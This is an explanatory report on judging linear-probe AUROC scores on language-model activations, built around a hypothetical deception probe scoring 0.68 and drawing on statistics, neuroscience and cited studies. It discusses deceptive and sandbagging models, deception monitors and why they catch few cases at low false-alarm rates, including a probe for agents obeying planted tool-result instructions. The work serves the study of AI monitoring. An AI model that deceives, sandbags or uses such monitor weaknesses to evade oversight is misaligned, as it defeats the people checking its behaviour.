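# Judging probe results from small samples: what an AUROC score shows about a language model's internal states

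## What a probe is and what its score is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict a label, such as whether the model is about to deceive its user. Training the probe does not change the language model. The researchers then score the probe on examples they kept out of its training, usually with a number called AUROC, and if the score is good, they tend to conclude that the model internally represents the property. Many of these studies use a few hundred labelled examples and models with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both are small by the standards of the field, so the scores need careful interpretation.

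### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises every list. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. The model's width is the number of entries in that list, typically 2,000 to 8,000.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the revision is a matter of addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's work roughly like this:

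activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, so "probing the residual stream at layer 12" means reading the total after twelve layers. Single entries in the list rarely have a clear meaning. Individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which is one reason to read the whole list at once.

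Even a short text produces many activations. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probed models ranging from Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers and a width of 2,048, to Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. For a 500-token text, Qwen2.5-3B produces 18,000 activations, or about 37 million numbers. An ordinary probe needs one list of numbers per text, so researchers usually take a single layer and use either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.

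The last token is a sensible place to look because attention can carry information there from earlier tokens. Goel and colleagues showed this happening. They gave models chains of arithmetic, some with an earlier answer silently replaced by a wrong one, and trained probes to tell the corrupted chains from the clean ones. Before the first layer, a probe on the last token did no better than chance, since that token is the same in both versions. After one layer, it had already made most of its eventual gain. EleutherAI, a research group, compared using the last token with averaging over tokens on two collections of datasets. Averaging generally did better on one collection and the last token on the other, so this choice can change a probe's score.

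### Building the probe

Suppose the label is "this transcript leads to deception". The researcher collects transcripts that lead to deception and transcripts that don't, runs each one through the model, and saves one activation per transcript. The resulting table has a row for each transcript, a column for each entry of the activation, and a column for the label. The researcher then fits the probe to this table using ordinary statistics, without further use of the language model.

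A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d·a_d + b

Here the a's are the entries, d is the width, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

Most researchers find the weights by logistic regression, which assigns each training transcript a loss that is larger when its score is wrong or close to zero. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, defines this loss as log(1 + e^(−y·score)), where y is +1 for a transcript with a falsehood and −1 for one without. For a transcript with a falsehood, the loss is about 0.05 at a score of 3, 0.69 at 0, and 3.05 at −3. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the training transcripts. Researchers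 commonly add a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from relying too heavily on the quirks of a few transcripts.

There is a cheaper way, which is to take the difference of the class means. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as the weights. With a width of 2, if the positives average (2, 1) and the negatives (0.5, 1), the weights are (1.5, 0) and the second entry drops out of the score. This method ignores how the entries vary together, which logistic regression takes into account, but it leaves nothing to tune. (The same difference has a second use as a "steering vector", which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way or the other.)

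*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) also builds its probes from class means, on the grounds that a concept is linearly decodable when the average activation shifts with the concept's value. It tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce, not how well the probe predicts new examples. This test is legitimate but weaker for most purposes, because two averages can differ reliably while the two classes overlap almost completely. From here on, "decodable" means that a probe can predict the label from activations, whether or not the model uses the information.

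### Scoring it: AUROC and held-out data

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With a handful of examples one can simply count. Say a probe has scored three positives at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and three negatives at 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20. That makes nine pairs of one positive and one negative:

| | Negative, 0.60 | Negative, 0.45 | Negative, 0.20 |
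|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.90 | right | right | right |
| Positive, 0.70 | right | right | right |
| Positive, 0.40 | wrong | wrong | right |

The probe ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. How impressive a value in between is depends on other factors that need separate discussion.

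AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives a detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags as the threshold for flagging changes, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ranked pairs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores above leaves it at 0.78, but accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 drops from four out of six to three out of six, because every transcript now falls below the threshold. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes whose scores run on different scales, but even a probe with a good AUROC needs a threshold before it can be used as an alarm.

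Held-out data are labelled examples that the researcher sets aside before training and uses only to score the finished probe. They are needed because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so its score on the training examples is almost no evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into several parts, often five. For each part, they train the probe on the other parts and score it on the one left out. They then report the average score or use it to choose a setting, such as the layer or the strength of the penalty.

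Both procedures assume that the held-out examples are new to the probe, but near-duplicates can violate this assumption. Goel and colleagues built their 1,400 arithmetic traces from 500 base problems, so an ordinary random split could put one version of a problem in the training set and another in the test set. They reran the analysis with all versions of each problem in the same set. The AUROC changed by at most 0.003, so near-duplicates were not a concern for their dataset, though they could be for others.

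For example, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) records activations from Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion parameters upwards, at the last token of each honest or deceptive response. It fits a logistic regression at every layer, tries four penalty strengths under three-fold cross-validation, and reports AUROC. On one dataset, the probe at the smallest model's best layer, the eighth of 26, reaches an AUROC of 0.999.

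### From "decodable" to "represented"

A held-out AUROC above chance, if it is not a fluke, supports the claim that someone who has the activation can guess the label better than someone who does not. People usually want to make a further claim about the model, that it represents the property. This step is so customary that papers seldom argue for it, though Goel and colleagues state it explicitly when they call linear decodability "the standard operationalisation of the claim that the model has encoded a feature". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise takes a probe's score to show whether a concept is encoded but not how.

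A linear probe's success gives some reason to think that the model represents the property, because the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's values. A more flexible classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the activation, and its success would then be due to the classifier rather than the model. A weighted sum can do much less of that. The model's own attention and MLP blocks also begin with this kind of operation, so the next layer could in principle extract whatever a linear probe can extract at a given layer.

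Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate two claims that the literature often treats as one. The first concerns formation, whether a feature becomes linearly readable as the model processes the input. The second concerns use, whether later computation draws on that feature to produce the output. A probe can provide evidence about formation but does not settle whether the feature is used. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same point about probes, and Goel and colleagues claim only decodability, not causation, for their own result.

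Even the claim about formation is narrower than the word "represents" suggests. In the definition that Lee and colleagues propose, a feature is linearly represented when some set of weights predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance, at a particular place in a particular model and over a particular distribution of inputs. To call a property "represented" on the basis of a modest score, a study must first fix the tolerance, and studies that report an AUROC and then make this claim usually have not done so. When a probe scores modestly, a better set of weights may still exist, because the probe is only one set, fitted to the examples at hand.

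A probe's score depends on its labels as well as its weights. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-workers on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99 per cent. The first result alone might have suggested that the model had no linear representation of the board. Barez and colleagues list "low accuracy, therefore not encoded" among the improper uses of probing, alongside "high accuracy, therefore the model uses it".

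*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, sorts claims about a probed property into three grades. Weak decodability means that a probe succeeds on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. Strong decodability requires the same probe to also succeed, without retraining, after the experimenters alter the inputs in ways that change the property. Steerability requires that editing the signal changes what the model does. An ordinary held-out AUROC establishes only weak decodability.

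### Where the method came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the habit of treating a probe's score as evidence about the model to two studies from 2015. Both trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems assigned to words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they probed.

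Alain and Bengio also saw that "information" was the wrong word for what their probes measured. No layer can add information about the input, since it works only with what the previous layer passes on. Layers can only change how easy the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains everything the picture does, but a person reading it couldn't recognize the lion in time to escape. Similarly, if a careful reader could tell from a transcript that deception is coming, the transcript already contains that information, so finding it in the activations is not surprising. The result is interesting only to the extent that a simple probe can extract the information.

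Alain and Bengio probed for the classes that their networks had learned to output, so nobody needed to ask whether the property mattered to the network. Researchers later began to probe for labels of their own choosing, which were not guaranteed to matter to the network. Belinkov observes that they still described good scores as evidence of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the terms, and that early work largely assumed that the model used what the probe had found.

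Reading a probe's score as evidence of a mental state is more tempting when the probe is for deception, because the label already names one. The LessWrong post *sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations* reports probes, trained on 32 examples, for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Within a few lines, the author moves from separability to intent, and to how hard it would be for a model to hide intent in its activations while still acting on it. The score alone does not justify that move. The author concedes that 32 examples is tiny and that models of this size are probably incapable of sophisticated deception, and presents the work as a proof of concept.

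### The running example

This report tests the inference on one hypothetical study. The model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The researchers have 300 transcripts that each stop just before the model's reply, and they have labelled 150 of them as leading to deception. They record the activation at the last token of each transcript and fit a linear probe by logistic regression on 240 of them, half positive. They test the probe on the other 60, also half positive, and get a held-out AUROC of 0.68.

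The 30 positive and 30 negative test transcripts make 900 pairs, of which the probe ranked 612 correctly and 288 the wrong way round. The probe has 2,048 weights and a constant, fitted to 240 examples. Because the transcripts stop before the reply, the probe cannot be picking up a lie that the model has already written, which is an advantage over a probe that reads the end of the response.

The researchers might report that the label is decodable from the activations. They might go further and write that the model represents its upcoming deception, or even that it intends to deceive. The claim about intention has its own criteria, and an AUROC alone cannot show that they are met. Each later section applies one test to the AUROC of 0.68.

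## What an AUROC of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 means

An AUROC of 0.68 can reasonably be read as barely better than a coin toss or as proof that the activations contain information about the label, depending on the question. A held-out AUROC is the right score for testing whether any signal exists, provided its excess over 0.5 is reliable. Whether the probe could serve as a monitor, raising an alarm when deception is coming, depends on the share of deceptive transcripts it catches at a tolerable false-positive rate and the share of its alarms that are right. Estimating these shares from the AUROC requires assuming something about how the scores are distributed.

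### Converting AUROC to separation

The probe's scores for transcripts that lead to deception form one distribution, and its scores for the rest form another. The separation, d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally spread out, the separation fixes the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula comes from subtracting the score of a random negative example from the score of a random positive one. The difference is normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, because the variances of two independent draws add. The probe ranks the pair correctly when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d/√2).

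| AUROC | Separation (d) | Positives caught at 1% false positives | Alarms that are right, if 1 case in 100 is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 6% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 13% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 46% |

The higher the AUROC already is, the more separation between the classes it takes to raise it by a given amount. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 takes 0.36 standard deviations of added separation, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 takes about 1.5.

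Real scores are never exactly normal, but this often matters little for the AUROC itself. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the formula and tested it on simulated data. For normally distributed data, it was very accurate up to an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. Its errors grew as the distributions became more lopsided, and of the other shapes they tried, it was least accurate for the log-normal, which has a long tail on one side. They also tried the formula on 9,298 heart-attack patients, using age to predict death within 30 days. The actual AUROC was 0.759. The formula gave 0.760 when they allowed the two groups to have different spreads, and 0.790 when they assumed equal ones.

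The last two columns of the table are much more fragile, because they depend on the tails of the distributions. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the AUROC for unequal spreads as Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Two probes with the same AUROC of 0.68 can therefore perform very differently at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A probe whose positives are twice as spread out as the negatives (μ = 1.05, σ = 2) catches 26 per cent of them, while one whose positives are half as spread out (μ = 0.52, σ = 0.5) catches practically none.

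### What 0.68 is worth as an alarm

With equal spreads, the detection rate follows from a formula that *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives:

share caught = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + d)

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33. For the running example this gives Φ(−2.33 + 0.66), or about 0.05.

Suppose the researchers run their probe on 10,000 new transcripts, 100 of which lead to deception, and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the harmless ones trigger an alarm. They get 99 false alarms and about 5 correct ones, so about 5 per cent of the alarms are correct. The probe misses the other 95 deceptive transcripts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch 30 of the 100, and one with 0.99 would catch 83, but false alarms would still outnumber correct ones.

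The last column depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common deception is among the transcripts. AUROC does not depend on it. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which probes for faulty tool calls, counts this as an advantage because it allows comparisons between models that make errors at different rates. But it also means that a balanced test set like the one in the running example can make a monitor look far better than it would be in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90 per cent of malicious queries and correctly passes 90 per cent of benign ones. If 8 queries in 100 are malicious, it flags about 7 of them, along with about 9 benign ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

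*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in actual detectors. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2 per cent of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80 per cent of them. If the negatives had all been ordinary benign runs, 11.7 per cent of its alerts would have been right, compared with only 3.9 per cent if they had all been "hard" negatives. A false-positive rate measured on easy negatives will therefore understate the rate on harder ones.

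The underlying difficulty is that AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and a monitor uses one. The part of the curve where the false-positive rate is below 1 per cent can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a probe can be excellent or useless there without much change in its AUROC. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) deals with this by plotting the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measuring the area between 0.1 and 10 per cent, which gives the low rates much more weight. The two goals can even conflict. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, retrained a monitor to do well specifically at false-positive rates up to 10 per cent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while its detection rate at a threshold meant for 10 per cent rose from 78 to 81 per cent, with fewer false alarms. (This was an exploratory analysis,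 and a version aimed at 5 per cent made detection worse.)

Real deception probes can also detect much less than the table predicts. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, replayed transcripts of AI agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations to spot reports containing false claims. The AUROC was 0.979. At that score, the equal-spread formula predicts that a probe will catch about 71 per cent of such reports with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but this probe caught 7 of 37 (18.9 per cent). With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it caught all 37. *AgentDecept* set these rates per turn of the conversation, not per conversation. Since a conversation has many turns, a threshold allowing false alarms in only 1 per cent of conversations would probably have to be stricter.

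That difference in counting can be large. If a monitor takes n readings of a harmless conversation, each with a false-positive rate p and independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao gives the example of p = 5 per cent, where ten readings produce a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm. In one of Gao's experiments, an agent read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and a probe predicted from the agent's activations whether the agent would follow it. The agent attempted each case ten times. Scored on single attempts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then set a threshold at which no more than 5 per cent of cases should produce a false alarm on any of their harmless attempts. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had followed the instruction at least once. The two results are compatible because the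 first concerns single attempts and the second concerns whole cases, but only the second resembles what an operator would experience.

The running example has too few negatives to set the threshold. With 30 in the test set, the smallest observable false-positive rate above zero is 1 in 30, or 3.3 per cent. By Gao's formula, certifying a limit of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 59 independent negatives, and a limit of 1 per cent takes 299. The researchers have 150 in total, and they used 120 of those to train the probe.

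### Why the same 0.68 can still be informative

An AUROC reliably above 0.5 on new transcripts is enough to show that the signal exists, even if the probe is useless as an alarm. With 60 test transcripts the confidence interval is wide, so that reliability needs checking before anyone depends on the result. Gao makes a similar distinction. Held-out ranking performance supports a claim about what is accessible in the activations, while a claim about alarms also needs a fixed threshold, enough cases and a measured false-alarm rate.

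Averaging several weak readings can also produce a strong one. Suppose the researchers could take ten readings of the same upcoming reply, each with a separation of 0.66 and with independent errors. Averaging them leaves the distance between the means unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √10. The separation rises to 0.66 × √10 = 2.09, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93. At 1 per cent false positives, the average would catch about 41 per cent of the deceptive transcripts, compared with 5 per cent for a single reading. Flagging a transcript whenever any one of the ten readings crosses the old threshold would catch about as many, 39 per cent, but with nearly 10 per cent false positives.

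Independent errors are hard to get, though, because readings from neighbouring tokens or layers of the same transcript tend to have the same errors. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them multiplies the separation by √(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)) rather than √n. With ρ = 0.2, averaging ten readings gives an AUROC of 0.81, and averaging more can't raise it above 0.85. With ρ = 0.5, ten readings give only 0.74. So I would treat 0.93 as an upper limit.

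Errors in the labels pull the score down too. Take balanced classes, and suppose that someone has flipped a share e of the labels at random. A pair made up of one labelled positive and one labelled negative has both labels right with probability (1 − e)², and the probe then ranks it correctly at its true rate. Both labels are wrong with probability e², which reverses the ranking. In the remaining pairs both transcripts belong to the same class, and the probe does no better than chance. Adding these up gives

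observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 therefore scores 0.71 when 15 per cent of the test labels are wrong. At the same error rate, the running example's measured AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to a true AUROC of 0.76. Even a perfect probe would score 0.68 if 32 per cent of the labels were wrong.

*Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) generalises the formula to unbalanced classes by replacing 1 − 2e with 1 − α − β, where α is the share of labelled positives that are really negative and β is the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. When positives are rare, a few labelling errors can change the measured AUROC a lot. If 1 transcript in 100 leads to deception and the labeller gets 1 per cent of each class wrong, half of the labelled positives are really negative, and a probe with a true AUROC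 of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.65.

The correction needs an independent estimate of e, for instance from a second round of labelling. Otherwise, researchers could raise any disappointing score by choosing a larger e. The correction also assumes that the errors are random. If the labeller tends to mark long transcripts as deceptive and the probe can detect length, the errors may raise the score.

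Randomness in the model's behaviour has the same effect as random label errors. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same transcript can lead to deception on one run and honesty on the next. Suppose half the transcripts have a 70 per cent chance of leading to deception and the other half a 30 per cent chance, and the researchers label each by a single run. A probe that distinguished the two halves perfectly would score only 0.70. Something like this happened in Gao's planted-instruction experiment, where 31 of the 82 cases produced both safe and unsafe attempts.

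### Small AUROCs in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have taken scores of this size seriously for thirty years. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) recorded from 299 neurons in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the visual cortex, while four monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a field of dots was moving in. When the motion was faint or absent, a monkey would give different answers to the same kind of stimulus. They tested whether a neuron's firing rate predicted the monkey's answer, using a measure they called choice probability. This is an AUROC in which the score is the firing rate and the positives are the trials where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, the one the neuron responds to most.

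The average was about 0.55, a separation of 0.18. Neurons fired roughly 7 per cent more on trials where the monkey chose their preferred direction. Only 25 to 29 per cent of the neurons, depending on the stimulus, differed significantly from chance on their own. When Britten and colleagues pooled the neurons, over tens of thousands of trials, they got values between 0.534 and 0.557. The probability of a deviation that large by chance was less than 1 in 2,000. Most values above 0.7 or 0.8 came from neurons with few trials, and Britten and colleagues attributed those values largely to chance.

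Later studies report similar numbers elsewhere in the visual system. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* reports an average of 0.54 for neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. *Processing of motion boundary orientation in macaque V2* reports 0.59 for a group of neurons in V2, another visual area.

The meaning of these small scores is more contentious. Britten and colleagues thought the neurons' signals fed into the monkey's decision. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the response and then stayed constant, whereas they expected feedback from the decision to build up gradually. It also disappeared when they moved the dots to a place the neuron didn't respond to. On this view, each neuron's score is low because the decision draws on many neurons. *A computational analysis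 of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses* (Shadlen, Britten and colleagues, 1996) explored this idea with a simulation that pooled the neurons' responses.

Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, challenged this interpretation with recordings from V2. If the neurons drive the choice, choice-related activity should be strongest when the stimulus most influences the decision. *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons*, the abstract of a talk on these findings, reports that choice-related activity and the stimulus's influence changed in opposite directions during a trial. It attributes part of the correlation between neural activity and choice to top-down signals resembling attention. Macke and Nienborg, in *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, list another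 possibility, a common input that affects both the neuron and the choice.

The dispute remains unsettled. In *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015) built a model in which an early bottom-up effect fades while a top-down one grows, so the choice probability stays level even as its cause changes. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) found an area where choice-related signals dominated the neurons' activity and could not be predicted from their responses to the stimulus. In *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021) reanalysed the original MT recordings and derived an approximate formula for choice probability that holds whether the signal flows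 forwards or backwards. A choice probability of 0.55 is therefore compatible with either direction, as one of 0.95 would be.

The precedent supports taking a small, reliable AUROC as evidence of a signal, but it only partly applies to probes. A single neuron may score low because it is one of many that could contribute to the choice. The probe in the running example already combines all 2,048 entries of the activation, using weights that the researchers fitted for the purpose. If it still reaches only 0.68, there must be another reason, such as wrong labels, chance, too few training examples, or a signal that is weak at that layer and token.

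## How a small training set lowers the score

The probe in the running example has far more weights than training transcripts, so only its held-out score is informative. With so few training examples, that score will usually be lower than the best linear probe's. An AUROC of 0.68 could therefore come from a weak signal, or from a strong one that the probe mostly fails to detect.

### Why the training score is worthless

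Suppose the researchers replace their labels with a coin toss for each transcript. A probe reproduces the tosses if its weights and constant give every "heads" transcript a score of +1 and every "tails" transcript a score of −1. These conditions are 240 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns. Unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent, the equations have a solution for every possible sequence of tosses, so a probe can reach a training AUROC of 1 even on random labels.

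In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can separate. If the points are in general position (in a plane, no three on one line), a classifier of width D can separate every labelling of up to D + 1 points, and exactly half of all labellings of 2(D + 1) points. In a plane, a straight line can separate every labelling of three points and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. For a classifier of width 2,048, the corresponding numbers of examples are 2,049 and 4,098.

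Logistic regression with a weak penalty will find such a separation. The difference of class means does almost as well, though it isn't designed to fit the training labels exactly. With random labels, 120 examples per class and noise of equal size in all 2,048 directions, its training AUROC is above 0.999. This is because each transcript's activation is included in one of the averages used to compute the weights, which pushes the transcript's score towards its own label.

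### What happens on new transcripts

For a difference-of-means probe, we can calculate how much a small training set lowers the score on held-out data. Assume that activations vary within each class with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the true class means are a distance δ apart. The best possible probe would project activations onto the line between the true means and achieve a separation of δ. Researchers have only m examples per class, so they use the difference between the sample means instead.

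The average of m examples differs from the true mean by a random error with variance 1/m in each entry. The difference between two such averages has an error with variance 2/m in each entry, so the squared length of the error over D entries is about 2D/m. This error points in a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the signal. The squared lengths of the signal and the error therefore add, and the weights have a length of about √(δ² + 2D/m).

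On new transcripts, the error part of the weights favours neither class on average, so the two mean scores still differ by δ². But the error does add noise, because the standard deviation of the scores equals the length of the weights. Dividing the one by the other gives

expected held-out separation ≈ δ² / √(δ² + 2D/m)

A true separation of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. In a study the size of the running example, δ² is then 4 and 2D/m is 34, so about nine-tenths of the weights' squared length is error. This reduces the separation to 0.65 and the AUROC to 0.68, the score the researchers got.

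| Training examples per class | Expected AUROC, 2,048 dimensions | Expected AUROC, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 120 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

On the training transcripts, the same argument gives a separation of √(δ² + 2D/m), or 6.2. This is 3.1 times the true separation, and the held-out separation is too small by the same factor.

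The last column of the table is there because the noise in real activations varies by direction. If the noise were confined to 100 directions, including the signal's, D in the formula would be 100 whatever the model's width. This value of D is called the effective dimension, and it can also exceed the width. If the noise in one direction has ten times the standard deviation of the noise along the signal, that direction harms a difference-of-means probe as much, on average, as 10,000 directions where the noise is the same as along the signal.

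Neuroscientists see this effect when they decode stimuli from neural recordings. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, simulated 50 neurons responding to two similar images, so they knew exactly how much information the responses carried. They varied the number of trials per image from 50 to 4,000 and ran 200 simulated experiments at each size. Estimates from the training trials were too high, estimates from held-out trials were too low, and the two converged slowly. The held-out estimate needed about 25 times as many trials as neurons to reach 90 per cent of the true information. The running example has less than one transcript per entry in the activation.

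### Learning curves

The researchers can't simply run the formula backwards to correct their score, because they don't know the effective dimension. These three situations would all produce an AUROC of 0.68 with 120 examples per class:

| Effective dimension | True AUROC | 30 per class | 120 per class | 480 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
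| 2,048 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The three cases differ in their learning curves, which plot the held-out score against the number of training examples. Researchers can trace the lower part of the curve by retraining the probe on random subsets of the data they have, but that is where the three cases look most alike. At 30 examples per class, their scores differ by 0.04, far too little to detect with 60 test transcripts. The scores differ clearly only with more training data than the researchers have collected. A curve that is still rising at 240 examples shows that the score understates the signal, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

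Measured curves show that this matters in practice. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, using 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models. Some probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, and others to detect replies that did what the user asked. Each AUROC below comes from probes trained only on conversations written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and is averaged over several evaluation datasets and repeated draws of the training set.

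| Training conversations | High-stakes situations | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 170 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With 590 conversations, the model appears to represent stakes and compliance with instructions about equally clearly. Someone who stopped at 80 would have concluded that it represents stakes clearly and compliance only vaguely.

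Checkervarty compared such curves by fitting a smooth function to each and finding how many examples it took to make half the eventual gain. The median was 22 for high-stakes probes and 164 for instruction probes. Most of this gap was due to the variety in the instruction datasets, which covered six kinds of failure, such as unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. Training on examples of one kind helped the probe little with the others. When the training examples were all of the kind being tested, half the gain took only about 11 examples for instruction and 7 for high-stakes. With real rather than generated conversations, it took between 9 and 17 examples across all the concepts tested, and the probes eventually scored 0.99 or higher. If those curves start from chance, the formula above implies an effective dimension of very roughly 300 to 500, well below the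 model's width. This is encouraging for small studies, though Checkervarty's probes were not difference-of-means probes.

However, these small numbers don't include the separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations that Checkervarty checked each probe against to decide when to stop training it. A probe "trained on 10 examples" therefore also relied on hundreds more.

A learning curve doesn't always rise towards the true value. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the instruction examples from a prompt that didn't describe the evaluation data, the AUROC rose to 0.78 at 80 conversations, then fell to 0.71 at 590 as more examples of the wrong kind made the probe worse. On Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model than the others, the instruction probes didn't learn the distinction at all. A flat curve may therefore mean that the signal is weak, that the model is too small to have it, or that the training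 examples differ too much from the test examples. How well the training data matches the test data can matter more than how much of it there is. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a LessWrong post about probes first trained on synthetic data, reports that adding just 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

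### Getting more from the examples there are

The usual remedy for a small training set is regularization, which penalizes large weights. With a very weak penalty, logistic regression reproduces the training labels exactly. If the penalty is very strong and the classes are balanced, the weights point in the same direction as the difference between the class means. The best setting is often in between, where the probe can learn to discount directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons without fitting the quirks of individual transcripts.

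It also takes labelled examples to find that setting. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probing methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets, using the last-token activations of Gemma-2-9B and 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. For logistic regression, they tried ten penalty strengths, from negligible to overwhelming, and kept whichever scored best on validation examples held back from training. At the smallest sizes, most of the methods had perfect validation scores, so those scores could not distinguish between them. The test sets, which averaged 1,945 examples, were large enough to reveal the differences.

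Their main question was whether sparse autoencoders would help. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero and many of them interpretable. If a few of those features capture a concept, a probe that reads only the most promising 16 or 128 should need fewer examples. However, adding these probes to a toolkit of ordinary ones brought no meaningful improvement at any training size, and the result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

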